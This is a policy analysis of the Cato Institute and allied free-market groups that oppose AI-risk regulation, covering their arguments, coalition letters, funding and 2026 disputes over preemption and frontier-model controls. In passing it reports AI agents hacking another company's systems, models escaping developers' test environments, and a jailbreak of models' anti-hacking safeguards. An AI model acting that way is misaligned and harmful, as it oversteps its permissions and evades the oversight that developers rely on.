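# The Cato Institute Among the Opponents of Regulation Driven by AI Risk

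## Permissionless innovation and how it became Cato's case on AI

The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank in Washington, founded in the 1970s with money from the industrialist Charles Koch. Its scholars argue for limited government in most areas of public policy, including taxes, trade, speech and technology. They oppose most AI-risk-driven regulation, meaning rules justified by the chance that advanced AI causes severe or catastrophic harm. The mildest of these rules require developers to publish a safety plan, and others require testing before release. The strictest is pre-approval, which bars a company from releasing a model until the government has cleared it. Pre-approval is also called licensing or an "FDA for AI", after the US drug regulator. Most proposals target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

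Other organizations share Cato's opposition. The R Street Institute is a free-market think tank in Washington, and the Mercatus Center is a market-oriented think tank at George Mason University in Virginia. The Abundance Institute is a newer think tank that promotes emerging technologies, including AI. NetChoice is a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon.

They share the doctrine of permissionless innovation, the view that the law should allow new technology by default and deal with harms as they appear. The rival precautionary principle would require developers to show that a technology is safe before the law allows it.

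### From cable television to language models

Cato's scholars supported permissionless innovation before it had that name, in their work on telephone and cable regulation in the 1990s. Lawrence Gasman argued in *Telecompetition* (1994) that regulators had neither the knowledge nor the motive to steer the information revolution, which left the free market as the only alternative. Gasman was Cato's director of telecommunications and technology studies when President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which most observers expected to remove the old controls. Gasman recalled in *Who Killed Telecom?* (2005) that the only dissenters were a few people of libertarian leanings who thought the act did not go far enough.

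Adam Thierer later treated the same act as a founding text. He wrote the doctrine's standard statement, *Permissionless Innovation*, at Mercatus, published it in 2014 and expanded it two years later. Thierer (2016) credited the act with sparing the internet the rules that governed older media and with shielding websites from liability for what their users post. A Clinton administration policy paper then said in 1997 that the private sector should lead. Thierer did not coin the phrase "permissionless innovation" but did much to popularize it, and he argued that what had worked for the internet should also govern drones, driverless cars, 3-D printing and medical devices. Cato also gave the idea a platform. Thierer wrote a later book, *Evasive Entrepreneurs*, for Cato and discussed the doctrine on a Cato project's podcast in 2019.

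Cato's first substantial AI papers applied these ideas to worries other than catastrophe. Inserra (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, was mainly concerned that rules against misinformation and hate speech would fix the views of governments and a few large companies into the tools people use to write and learn. Inserra took the term "permissionless innovation" and most of the remedies from Thierer's work, and described machines that destroy humanity as a theme from *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* and as part of a "moral panic". Joshua Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation*, made the economic case against state laws. The public anxieties Levine listed were deepfakes, lost jobs and the power of big corporations, not extinction or mass-casualty weapons.

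By September 2026 it was harder to treat the fear as something from films, because voters were raising it with politicians. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, described voters in suburban New Jersey asking their member of Congress about self-improving machines taking over the world. They had been reading about autonomous agents from OpenAI that hacked into another company's systems in July, and about criminals and state-backed groups using Anthropic's models to design bombs and pathogens. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the danger on September 12. Two days later Cato published a reply by its technology scholar Jennifer Huddleston, *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026). It argued that people have found better ways to handle such concerns, which balance the risks "without shutting down innovation". Thierer had offered the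 same remedy for drones.

### The steps of the argument

The case starts from the burden of proof. Thierer's default is "innovation allowed", and whoever wants a precautionary rule must show, with a cost-benefit analysis, why experiment should stop. Thierer (2024), by then at R Street, told a House subcommittee that President Biden's executive order on AI treated new services as "guilty until proven innocent". Inserra wanted most applications held innocent until proven guilty. They have a sound point, since nobody can prove a general-purpose technology harmless and a rule that demands such proof amounts to a ban. But the burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin, because whichever side carries it then loses. AI's own makers cannot predict its abilities, so the choice of who carries the burden settles much of the dispute before anyone has examined a risk.

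Thierer puts the burden on the regulator because of opportunity cost, the benefits someone gives up by choosing one course over another. These losses are easy to miss because people don't notice the absence of a product that never existed. His best example is the internet. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that commercial use of its forerunner, the ARPAnet, was illegal, and the size of that loss became visible only after the government lifted the restriction in the early 1990s. Levine similarly divided the cost of AI rules into short-run costs, which are the expense of administering the rule and the output that firms forgo, and the long-run loss of inventions that never appear, such as a drug or an early warning of a natural disaster.

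Levine cites Europe as evidence of the size of this loss. The seven largest US technology firms have 20 times the market value of the seven largest in the European Union, and American startups drew 165 percent more venture capital in 2023. Levine called regulation "a key culprit", but the comparison cannot separate the effect of technology rules from that of other differences between the two economies, and Inserra's paper itself lists general business regulation among the causes. The comparison supports the claim that heavy regulation can be costly, but it provides no estimate of what one safety rule for a handful of AI developers would cost.

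Regulation may also benefit the companies it is meant to restrain. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Inserra argued that large AI companies accept rules they can afford because the same rules keep out competitors. Levine expected capture to set in through audits and impact assessments, which favor firms with big legal departments, and cited Europe's data protection law as an earlier case of rules that burdened startups but that incumbents could absorb.

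Another part of the case is the history of false alarms. Thierer uses "technopanic" to mean a burst of public fear about a new technology that mostly fades as people adapt. He argued that such fears spread because bad news sells, older people idealize the past, and interest groups gain money or attention from alarm. In his account, the harm comes from laws that legislators pass at the peak of the fear, and from a "risk mismatch" in which imaginary dangers crowd out serious ones. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, an Abundance Institute paper, extends this argument to existential risk, which it claims gets most of the press attention while other risks get little. In September 2026, comparisons between AI fears and past false alarms were widespread in the network. R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, by Marc Hyden, compared AI fears to those about the Mayan calendar. A week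 later, in the Cato post *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, Schlott (2026) expressed suspicion of any issue on which everyone suddenly becomes "very populist and passionate".

A record of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. It is a reason to start out sceptical of the next alarm, but it cannot show that the next one is false, and the people who study AI failures base their concerns on those failures. The motives Thierer listed may explain why a fear spreads, whether or not the fear is right.

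The last step in the argument is that existing law should be the first remedy for any harms that do appear. Inserra pointed out that a swindler who uses AI is still committing fraud, which prosecutors can charge. Thierer told Congress that the federal government already has 436 departments and 2.2 million civilian workers, many of them applying product recalls, consumer protection and civil rights law to AI, and that courts can handle risks nobody foresaw. Beyond existing law, both writers favour "soft law", which covers voluntary standards, industry best practice and outside certification. Society also learns to deal with new harms, as it did with the "Nigerian prince" email scam, which most people now ignore.

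### Harms that courts cannot undo

The most serious objection to the doctrine is that this remedy assumes the harm can be put right afterwards. A court can order a fraudster to repay the money, but it can do nothing for the victims of an engineered pandemic, and the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to what the company is worth. Lawsuits also take years, while a swarm of software agents can act in hours. The July hacking episode is an intermediate case, because it was fast and autonomous but was also the kind of wrong that computer-crime law and civil suits already cover.

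Readers of the first edition most often asked when precaution makes sense, and Thierer answered in a section of the second edition. There he accepts preemptive rules where a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, which is the ground on which governments restrict uranium and bazookas. He called this narrower rule an "anti-catastrophe principle" and thought it might justify "at least a light version" of precaution. Inserra made a similar allowance for autonomous weapons able to wage war. The doctrine therefore does not rule out all regulation driven by AI risk, and the two sides disagree over whether frontier models meet its conditions. An AI-assisted pandemic would plainly be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but they dispute whether it is probable or immediate. Thierer listed harms with a "distant / unclear timeline" among those that generally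 do not warrant precaution.

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, argue against a policy of waiting. They cite Thierer as an example of the libertarian writers who would leave AI to the market, and they accept much of the case for doing so. They think overregulation of nuclear power led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution, and they reject both licensing and the strict precautionary principle. But they argue that nobody would leave the private purchase of nuclear weapons to the market, and that a truly transformative AI could matter as much to armies. Government could not improvise a response at that point, because hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years. A state that starts once the danger is unmistakable will therefore probably start too late. The same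 objection applies to Thierer's condition of immediacy, because the years needed to prepare will have passed once a harm counts as immediate.

They conclude that governments should spend heavily on the capacity to regulate but regulate little for now. They propose requiring companies to report safety information to government and publish some of it, protecting whistleblowers, and adding audits later. Even if the spending on capacity had a 95 percent chance of being wasted, they write, the remaining 5 percent would justify it. This argument depends on their opening assumption that there is a real possibility of AI becoming as consequential as the industrial revolution within ten years. They suspect that people trust the market approach because they doubt this possibility, often without saying so.

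Libertarian writers had answers to this kind of argument before the essay appeared in April 2026. One is to deny the danger. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, reviewing a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts human extinction, objected that the book defines intelligence as the power both to predict the world and to steer it, and so builds its conclusion into its premise. That objection may weaken a claim that doom is inevitable, but Winter and Bullock's argument requires only that catastrophe be possible. Thierer's own answer is that precaution carries risks too, since steps against one catastrophe can bring on another. Winter and Bullock accept this, and add that AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Thierer's argument is strongest against bans and delays, and weaker against a reporting rule like the one the Biden administration proposed, under which,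 by their estimate, about five companies would have sent the government an email every few months. Thierer did object that the executive order behind that rule turned a 1950s law for encouraging production into a means of restricting it, but Congress could resolve that complaint about legal authority by passing a statute.

Frazier (2026), writing from within Cato, gave a milder response in *The AI Future*, recommending "iterative governance" as a course between doom and hype. This is closer to Winter and Bullock's position than to simple advice to wait. The strongest libertarian worry may be one that Winter and Bullock raise themselves, that regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place. An agency with staff, data and flexible powers will look for occasions to use them.

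### SB 1047, duty by duty

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, shows how the steps apply to an actual bill. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a set amount of computing power. Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", which included mass casualties from weapons, and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would check compliance each year. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and could not punish employees who raised concerns.

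Cato's papers never apply the doctrine to this list, and Levine mentions the bill only in passing, but it is easy to infer which objections fit which duties. The burden-of-proof objection applies to the testing duty and the bar on release, because the developer would have had to satisfy itself, and the state if challenged, that the risk was reasonable. This still fell some way short of pre-approval, since no official had to sign off before a launch. The duties that applied before training raise the problem of opportunity cost, because they would have added expense and delay to models that might never hurt anyone. The objection to the audits is capture. Inserra lists third-party certification among the good alternatives to regulation, so a Cato scholar would object to making the audits compulsory. Inserra also thinks companies should stop their models from giving out instructions for bioweapons,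 but would again leave this to the companies.

Permissionless innovation provides a much weaker case against incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Both respond to events or specific evidence, which is how the law should work under that doctrine. The only argument against them is the general cost of compliance.

The complaint that the bill regulated development instead of misuse combines several of these steps. Thierer had told Congress to judge AI systems by their outputs, not their inputs, and Levine wrote that laws on models pose the greatest threat because the burden falls on the technology itself. SB 1047 based its duties on a model's training budget, so a company could have broken the law before its model had done anything. Someone who later used the model to build a weapon would have faced only existing criminal law. Opponents thought this was backwards, like regulating engines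 to stop bad driving. The reply is again the irreversibility argument, that only the developer can add safeguards before release and nobody can recall the copies once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The bill also defined its central prohibition by an outcome, critical harm, so it did not regulate inputs alone.

The bill was a poor target for the charge of regulatory capture because its $100 million threshold exempted nearly every startup. Winter and Bullock think its drafters added the threshold for that reason, but they object that it would have been outdated within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending under $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would have an agency define which models the law covers and revise the definition as the technology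 changes. They admit that this would give power to officials who answer to voters less directly than legislators do. A reader of Levine would see a worse problem, because large firms have the most reason to capture an agency with discretion over who falls under the law.

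## People, letters, court briefs and money that connect the groups

R Street and NetChoice urged Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 in a joint letter that Cato did not sign. All three organizations oppose this kind of law on similar grounds, but that is weak evidence that they cooperate, because people who start from the same economic views tend to reach the same conclusions. Careers, joint letters, court filings and financial accounts are better evidence of how the free-market network operates. This network consists of the think tanks, trade associations and advocacy groups that oppose most regulation driven by AI risk.

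### Careers and co-authors

Adam Thierer has worked at several of these groups. In *Articles by Adam Thierer*, he lists the posts he held before R Street. He was a fellow in economic policy at the Heritage Foundation, a large conservative think tank, then director of telecommunications studies at Cato, and then president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, which studied the digital economy. From 2010 to 2022 he was at Mercatus.

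Thierer also writes with people at the other groups. A running list of his AI work, Thierer (2025), includes five articles with Neil Chilson, who now heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute. One, from June 2023, attacked AI licensing and the idea of an "FDA for Algorithms". Thierer was at R Street when he co-wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* for Abundance. In 2018 he published a law review article on soft law with Ryan Hagemann and Jennifer Huddleston, who is now at Cato.

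Huddleston's career is the most direct staff link between Cato and the technology industry. NetChoice's *Jennifer Huddleston*, a staff profile from her time as the association's policy counsel, lists her earlier jobs as research fellow at Mercatus and director of technology policy at the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank. While at NetChoice she wrote an op-ed arguing that people should see AI as a tool, not "a spooky villain". Her reply to Dario Amodei at Cato in 2026 continued a position she had taken while working for a trade association whose members build AI. She had worked at Mercatus and written with Thierer before she joined NetChoice, so it is more likely that NetChoice hired someone who already agreed with it than that she got her views from its members.

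Cato also published a paper on state and local AI laws by Joshua Levine, then a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, another Washington think tank. Cato promoted the paper with a discussion among Levine, Huddleston, Cato technology research fellow Matthew Mittelsteadt, and Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum. Mario Ottero, who analyzes technology policy for the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, previously worked on Cato's Human Progress project, according to the group's page *Mario Ottero*.

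Three Mercatus scholars, Tyler Cowen, Veronique de Rugy and David Beckworth, are adjunct scholars at Cato. The title is weak evidence of close ties between the two groups, because the list of adjuncts in the Cato Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) also includes people at the Heritage Foundation, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and a California utility company.

Shared events are even weaker evidence of a connection, because organizers in Washington routinely invite people who disagree. Huddleston hosted Thierer at a Cato discussion of European and American AI policy on September 12, 2023, and Thierer spoke at another Cato event on AI in December 2024. But two days after the first event, he debated frontier AI regulation at the Brookings Institution, following remarks by a Democratic member of Congress. Five days after the second, he joined a Federalist Society panel with Chilson and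 with Satya Thallam of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Kevin Frazier, then an assistant professor of law at St. Thomas University, was also on that panel and has since written for Cato.

Papers from different organizations use the same terms and examples partly because a small group of people developed the argument together over about a decade, writing articles together and taking the argument with them from job to job. This is common in policy research and doesn't show that any of these organizations directs another.

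### Who signed the letters

A joint letter is better evidence of coordination, because someone has to draft the text and each organization has to agree to it. R Street Institute published the letter against SB 1047 on August 27, 2024, in *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). Its eight signatories included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, a center-left coalition of technology companies. Chamber of Progress called it a "tech industry letter" in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

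On January 28, 2026, a much larger group asked Congress to temporarily preempt, or override, certain state AI laws. Americans for Prosperity, which Charles Koch and his brother David founded, organized the letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Thierer signed for R Street, Chilson for Abundance, and Nathan Leamer for Build American AI, an advocacy group where he is executive director. Other signers included the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Consumer Technology Association and about a dozen state-level organizations, such as Arizona's Goldwater Institute. On March 24, Independent Women (2026), a conservative women's organization, published a letter in which many of the same groups praised the White House's new framework for federal AI legislation and urged Congress to adopt it.

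| Organization | Veto of SB 1047, August 2024 | Temporary preemption, January 2026 | White House framework, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| R Street | Signed | Signed | No |
| Abundance Institute | No | Signed | Signed |
| Americans for Prosperity | No | Signed | Signed |
| Build American AI | No | Signed | Signed |
| Cato | No | No | No |
| Mercatus | No | No | No |
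| All signatories | 8 | 43 | 32 |

Of the 32 signatories in March, 28 had also signed in January, so these two letters came from a coalition that can assemble quickly. The California coalition was different. Only NetChoice and R Street signed both the letter to Newsom and the January letter to Congress, and the others who wrote to Newsom were mostly business and technology groups, not conservative advocacy groups. Abundance joined only the federal coalition.

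Cato's absence is harder to interpret. In *Funding Sources*, a page on its finances and independence, Cato states that it "does not take organizational positions on matters of policy" and that its scholars hold their views independently. It also says that it does not lobby. Those rules give Cato a reason not to sign a letter to Congress even if all its scholars agree with the letter, so the missing signature is not evidence of disagreement. The absence of Mercatus, and of R Street in March, is not evidence of disagreement either. An organization may object to a single sentence or miss the deadline, or the organizers may never have asked it to sign.

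The rule is also less strict than it sounds, since Cato signs court briefs, some jointly with trade associations. These three letters are only a sample. Thierer lists others from 2024, including one in which more than 20 groups opposed a Texas AI bill.

Cato has not signed the letters, but it does meet with legislators. According to its annual report, it held 320 meetings with congressional offices in 2024 and 285 with state legislators and senior policy staff, across all subjects. The number of staff who handle this work grew from 4 to at least 13 between 2022 and 2024.

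### Cato's briefs for NetChoice

Cato and NetChoice have worked together most openly in court. Cato has repeatedly supported NetChoice in lawsuits over internet speech by filing amicus briefs, which are submitted to inform the judges by someone who is not a party to the case. The first cases concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies could moderate users' posts. Cato supported NetChoice's challenge to the Florida law in a federal appeals court in 2021, as NetChoice (2021) reported. It then did the same in the Texas case, and backed NetChoice again when both cases reached the Supreme Court as *Moody v. NetChoice* and *NetChoice v. Paxton*.

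In February 2025 the Cato Institute (2025) supported NetChoice against a California law that required parental consent before a minor could use a personalized feed. The trial judge had doubted that a feed expresses anything when an algorithm only responds to what the user does. Cato replied that the Supreme Court had settled the point in *Moody*, which protects compiling other people's speech whether or not the compiler agrees with it. A shopping mall can lose such a case because it sells goods and doesn't claim to curate speech, but people visit a social media site to read and watch what it has selected.

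In December 2023 NetChoice (2023), Cato, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also submitted a joint brief in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about whether federal officials had unlawfully pressed platforms to remove posts. The four supported neither side, but argued that when officials coerce a website into removing speech, the government, not the website, should answer for it in court. They had already filed jointly in two related cases that term.

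Court rules require filers to state who paid for a brief. For the California filing, Cato declared that nobody else had contributed money and that no lawyer for either party had written any of it, so NetChoice could not have commissioned it. The statement in *Murthy* rules out only money from outside the filers and their lawyers, so the three trade associations may have paid most of the cost.

Cato's lawyers were also pursuing a general rule about property and compelled speech in these cases. Their Supreme Court brief asked the justices to overrule *PruneYard*, a 1980 decision that let California force a shopping center to admit people handing out political leaflets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cato Amicus Brief in the Texas and Florida Social Media Cases* quotes a summary in which Cato conceded that NetChoice could win even if *PruneYard* stood. A group that only wanted to help NetChoice win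 would have had little reason to add this harder request.

Organizations far from the free-market network also supported NetChoice. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that often favors regulating technology companies, described its support in *NetChoice Supreme Court Amicus Brief*. EFF (2025), a digital rights organization, joined the American Civil Liberties Union in opposing a Mississippi law on minors' use of social media. The briefs show that Cato and NetChoice cooperate on free speech, but not that they are allied on catastrophic AI risk, which was not at issue in any of these cases. Cato has also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though it had criticized the company's chief executive for alarmism.

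### What the accounts show

Corporations gave Cato $1.93 million in the year to March 2026, about 2.6 percent of its operating revenue of $74.26 million, according to the Cato Institute's *Fiscal Year 2026 Financial Results* (2026). The corporate share was also 2.6 percent a year earlier. Individuals gave $48.08 million and foundations $5.62 million. Other income, much of it from investments, was unusually high at $18.15 million, which reduced each donor group's share of revenue. Corporations gave 3.5 percent of total donations.

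The Cato Institute's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) reports revenue of $69.2 million for the same year. This figure is probably lower because the form excludes gains on investments that Cato still holds. The corporate share of this revenue is 2.8 percent.

These figures make it unlikely that Cato as a whole depends on money from technology companies, but they are weaker evidence about its work on AI. Cato's 2024 report listed five people in its technology department. Pay and benefits at Cato averaged about $94,000 per employee in the year to March 2026, so five people would cost roughly $470,000, a quarter of what corporations gave. A few companies could cover that with gifts that made up only a small share of Cato's total revenue. Cato says it does no contract research and no work that donors direct, although it also says that it honors "donor intent". The revenue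 totals do not separate out gifts from technology companies or gifts for technology research, so they do not show whether those companies fund the AI work. The corporate figure also excludes any gifts technology executives make as individuals.

Google gives money to Cato, R Street, Mercatus, Abundance and NetChoice. All five appear in *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025), Google's list of the organizations that receive the most substantial contributions from its US policy team. The list also includes hundreds of others, among them the ACLU, Brookings, Public Knowledge and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that often opposes Cato. It gives no amounts, so it doesn't show whether any group depends on Google's money.

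Six of the eight signatories of the SB 1047 letter are on the list, and Google trains models of the kind that bill covered. The list names recipients for 2025, the year after the letter, so some of the six may not have had Google's support when they wrote to Newsom. Still, the overlap is a reason to read the letter partly as the industry's own view, which is also how Chamber of Progress presented it.

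Mercatus has had other technology donors. In *Working the Refs* (2021), the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of the industry, used the companies' own disclosures to identify 58 organizations that had received money from all three of Google, Facebook and Amazon since 2015. Mercatus was one, along with the Democratic and Republican governors' associations. The three companies together funded at least 771 organizations, so being on that longer list means little. Funding from all three is less common, but it doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions.

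NetChoice is a trade association, so it openly represents the interests of its member companies. When Cato or R Street takes the same position, it is unclear whether they would hold it without corporate money. Cato was arguing against telecommunications regulation before Google existed, which suggests that its scholars would hold the position anyway.

### Charles Koch and the fight over Cato's ownership

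Charles Koch's support mattered far more to Cato's beginnings than any technology company's support has mattered to it since. Cato dates its founding to 1977, but its tax return lists 1974 as its year of formation and Kansas as its legal home, because the legal entity began as the Charles Koch Foundation in Wichita and changed its name later. Ed Crane ran the institute as president from 1977 to 2012.

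Cato had shareholders, which is unusual for a nonprofit. By 2011 there were four with equal stakes: Charles Koch, David Koch, Crane and the economist William Niskanen. Niskanen died that October, and in March 2012 the Koch brothers sued, arguing that his shares could not pass to his widow. A victory would have given them control, and Crane and his supporters feared that Cato would become part of the brothers' political operation. A settlement in June 2012 abolished the shares and put Cato under a board that chooses its own members, and Crane agreed to retire.

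Charles Koch was not on the board in June 2025, and none of the 13 directors was listed as an officer of a large technology company. Relations between Koch and Cato have clearly recovered, since he won its Milton Friedman Prize in 2025, according to the Cato Institute's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). But neither founding money nor the prize amounts to control of Cato, which the Koch brothers sued for and did not get. Cato's absence from the January 2026 letter on preemption fits that history. Americans for Prosperity, the Kochs' own advocacy group, gathered 42 other signatures for the letter.

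## Where Cato differs from its allies, and where its own scholars differ

Cato did not sign the January 2026 letter on preemption, but its scholars want most of what the signers asked for. Differences within the free-market network are clearer on two other issues: the use of executive power by a president whom the network mostly supports on AI, and whether frontier models need oversight specific to them. Cato's own scholars disagree with one another on the second issue.

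### Preemption

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. A Cato Institute post called it "a positive step" because it recognized that a patchwork of state rules could disrupt AI at a critical time and that many AI questions cross state lines. The post also suggested that the order might revive an old constitutional argument. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have long inferred from it that a state may not too heavily burden business beyond its borders. The post's author had made this argument about state privacy laws in 2019 and thought it relevant to the Justice Department's review of state AI laws.

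The author accepted that Washington, rather than the states, should set the rules, but had two reservations about doing so by executive order. A later president could revoke the order, as could Trump if he changed his mind, and its directions to the Federal Trade Commission raised "uncertainties and concerns".

Huddleston made the same point more firmly in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 300-page draft of a federal AI law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) welcomed the draft "regardless of its specifics", arguing that a national framework is Congress's job and that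 neither the states nor "impermanent White House executive orders" can provide one.

Overriding the states is awkward for people who distrust central government. A Cato Institute post on the White House's March 2026 framework responds by dividing AI into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. It argues that the federal government should lead on model development, which affects the whole country, while states keep their zoning powers and their laws on fraud and child protection. Frazier, in a Cato Institute statement released the same day, said the founders had designed the Constitution so that Americans would "sink or swim together". The R Street Institute had already argued that federalism means dividing responsibilities among governments, not "states' rights". This is a reasonable case for having one rule on how companies train models, but it doesn't settle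 how strict that rule should be, or whether Congress should override state safety laws before it has a replacement.

Cato's allies take much the same position. Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee on September 18 that "Congress needs to act promptly" on a national framework. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, wrote in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* that the White House had "laudably endorsed a single, consistent national standard". NetChoice and the Abundance Institute signed both 2026 letters supporting preemption. Mercatus signed neither, but that is not evidence that its scholars disagree.

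Cato's scholars may accept some federal oversight in return for preemption. In October 2026 Juan Londoño, a technology policy analyst at Cato, reviewed a framework for frontier AI from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Cantwell wants the national laboratories and federal experts in cyber, biological and nuclear security to lead the testing of frontier models, according to the committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. This is a larger role for government than permissionless innovation normally allows. But in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) thought a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, provided it was "a unifying, preemptive statute".

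### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Cato's clearest break with the Trump administration came over Anthropic. The company sold AI to the Department of Defense but would not supply it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the department ended its contracts with Anthropic and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Cato, the label barred every federal contractor from working with Anthropic in any capacity. Anthropic sued, and Cato filed an amicus brief supporting the company, together with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), EFF, Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association.

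They argued that Anthropic's engineers shape the answers of Claude, its AI model, by choosing training data and writing instructions, much as editors shape a newspaper. They said the First Amendment therefore protects those choices, and that the department had punished the company for refusing to change them. As evidence of motive, they quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had criticized Anthropic's "ideological whims" and called its stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles".

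Cato had used similar reasoning in its briefs for NetChoice, which concerned the editorial choices of social media companies. If the design of a model is protected speech, a developer could also challenge a safety law that required it to change a model to prevent catastrophic misuse. A court could still side with Anthropic without going that far, because punishing one company for its views is a much clearer violation than applying the same safety rule to every developer.

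The judge issued a preliminary injunction against the government but declined to rule on how the military may use AI. Huddleston (2026), in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, agreed that this was a matter for Congress. She proposed limits on how agencies use the data they hold, an end to government purchases of bulk data from brokers, reform of foreign intelligence surveillance, and warrants or similar approval before police use some AI tools. On weapons, she thought it reasonable to expect an accountable human to be involved in any decision to kill. All of these rules would restrain the government rather than the development of AI. The lawsuit was still open in July, when the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) expected a resolution in late summer or fall.

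Cato's scholars also objected on practical grounds, pointing out that by blacklisting Anthropic the government might have denied itself access to Claude Mythos. The model, which Anthropic announced in April, is unusually good at finding security flaws, and some agencies were using it despite the blacklisting.

The dispute also affected Cato's response to the White House's March framework, which asked Congress to stop federal officials from coercing AI companies over content. Cato's post approved of the framework's light-touch approach but found "an apparent hypocrisy" in that request, given the administration's treatment of Anthropic.

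### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that created the first federal review of frontier models, as Liu (2026) recounts in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*. The review was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any intention of licensing models. But on June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the United States had applied export controls to the chips that train AI but never before to a model.

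In a May op-ed for the *Washington Examiner*, Londoño urged the administration to keep its light touch and avoid "rigid rules". By July, he was comparing its conduct unfavorably with FDA-style approval, the regime that libertarians most often warn against. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, still called such approval "deeply flawed", because it invites regulatory capture and lets officials punish companies they dislike. But he argued that an agency created by Congress has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, publish its reasons and allow appeals. The White House had done none of this. It relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted. Londoño called the result "a licensing system in disguise" and asked Congress to replace it with a statute that covered only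 significant risks and limited the regulator's power.

Londoño warned that companies that skip the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Yet Anthropic maintained that it had tested the model with government officials and been assured that it was safe. The episode is good evidence that the process was arbitrary, but poor evidence that the government punishes companies for refusing to take part. The claim that informal control may be worse than an FDA also depends on which drawbacks are compared. The informal system offers less due process and predictability, but the models were back within weeks, while a formal regime could delay every model it covered. Anthropic also brought Fable back with tighter safeguards, so some AI safety advocates might count the intervention as a success. Londoño answers that outsiders cannot check this, because they don't know what made the model too dangerous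 or safe enough.

A July commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, where Winter and Bullock work, also called the June decision "a de facto licensing regime" and noted that commentators on both the safety and innovation sides had reached the same conclusion. It treated the episode as a reason for federal legislation on the national security risks of advanced models. Londoño also wanted legislation, but mainly to limit the government. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance praised the White House three months before the controls, so its praise is not evidence for either side of this dispute.

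Cato's scholars had also objected to export licensing under a Democratic president. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Matthew Mittelsteadt of Cato told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that a lot of training does not by itself make an AI "intelligent or risky".

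Secrecy became the main complaint in August, when news reports indicated that the White House would not publish its testing framework. Londoño asked in the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026) how the public would know that the tested models had no "major misalignment issues" or "substantial loss-of-control risk". Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct it. AI safety advocates use such terms more often in their writing than Cato does. Londoño did not say how likely he thought these dangers were, but he said that a testing regime meant to reassure people must at least address them. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear even which models it covered.

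### A FINRA for AI

Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school and an adjunct research fellow at Cato, has gone further than his Cato colleagues in describing what oversight of frontier models could look like. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier 2026) begins with recent incidents in which AI models escaped their developers' test environments. Frazier calls cybersecurity, biological, surveillance and loss-of-control risks "very much real" and thinks existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them.

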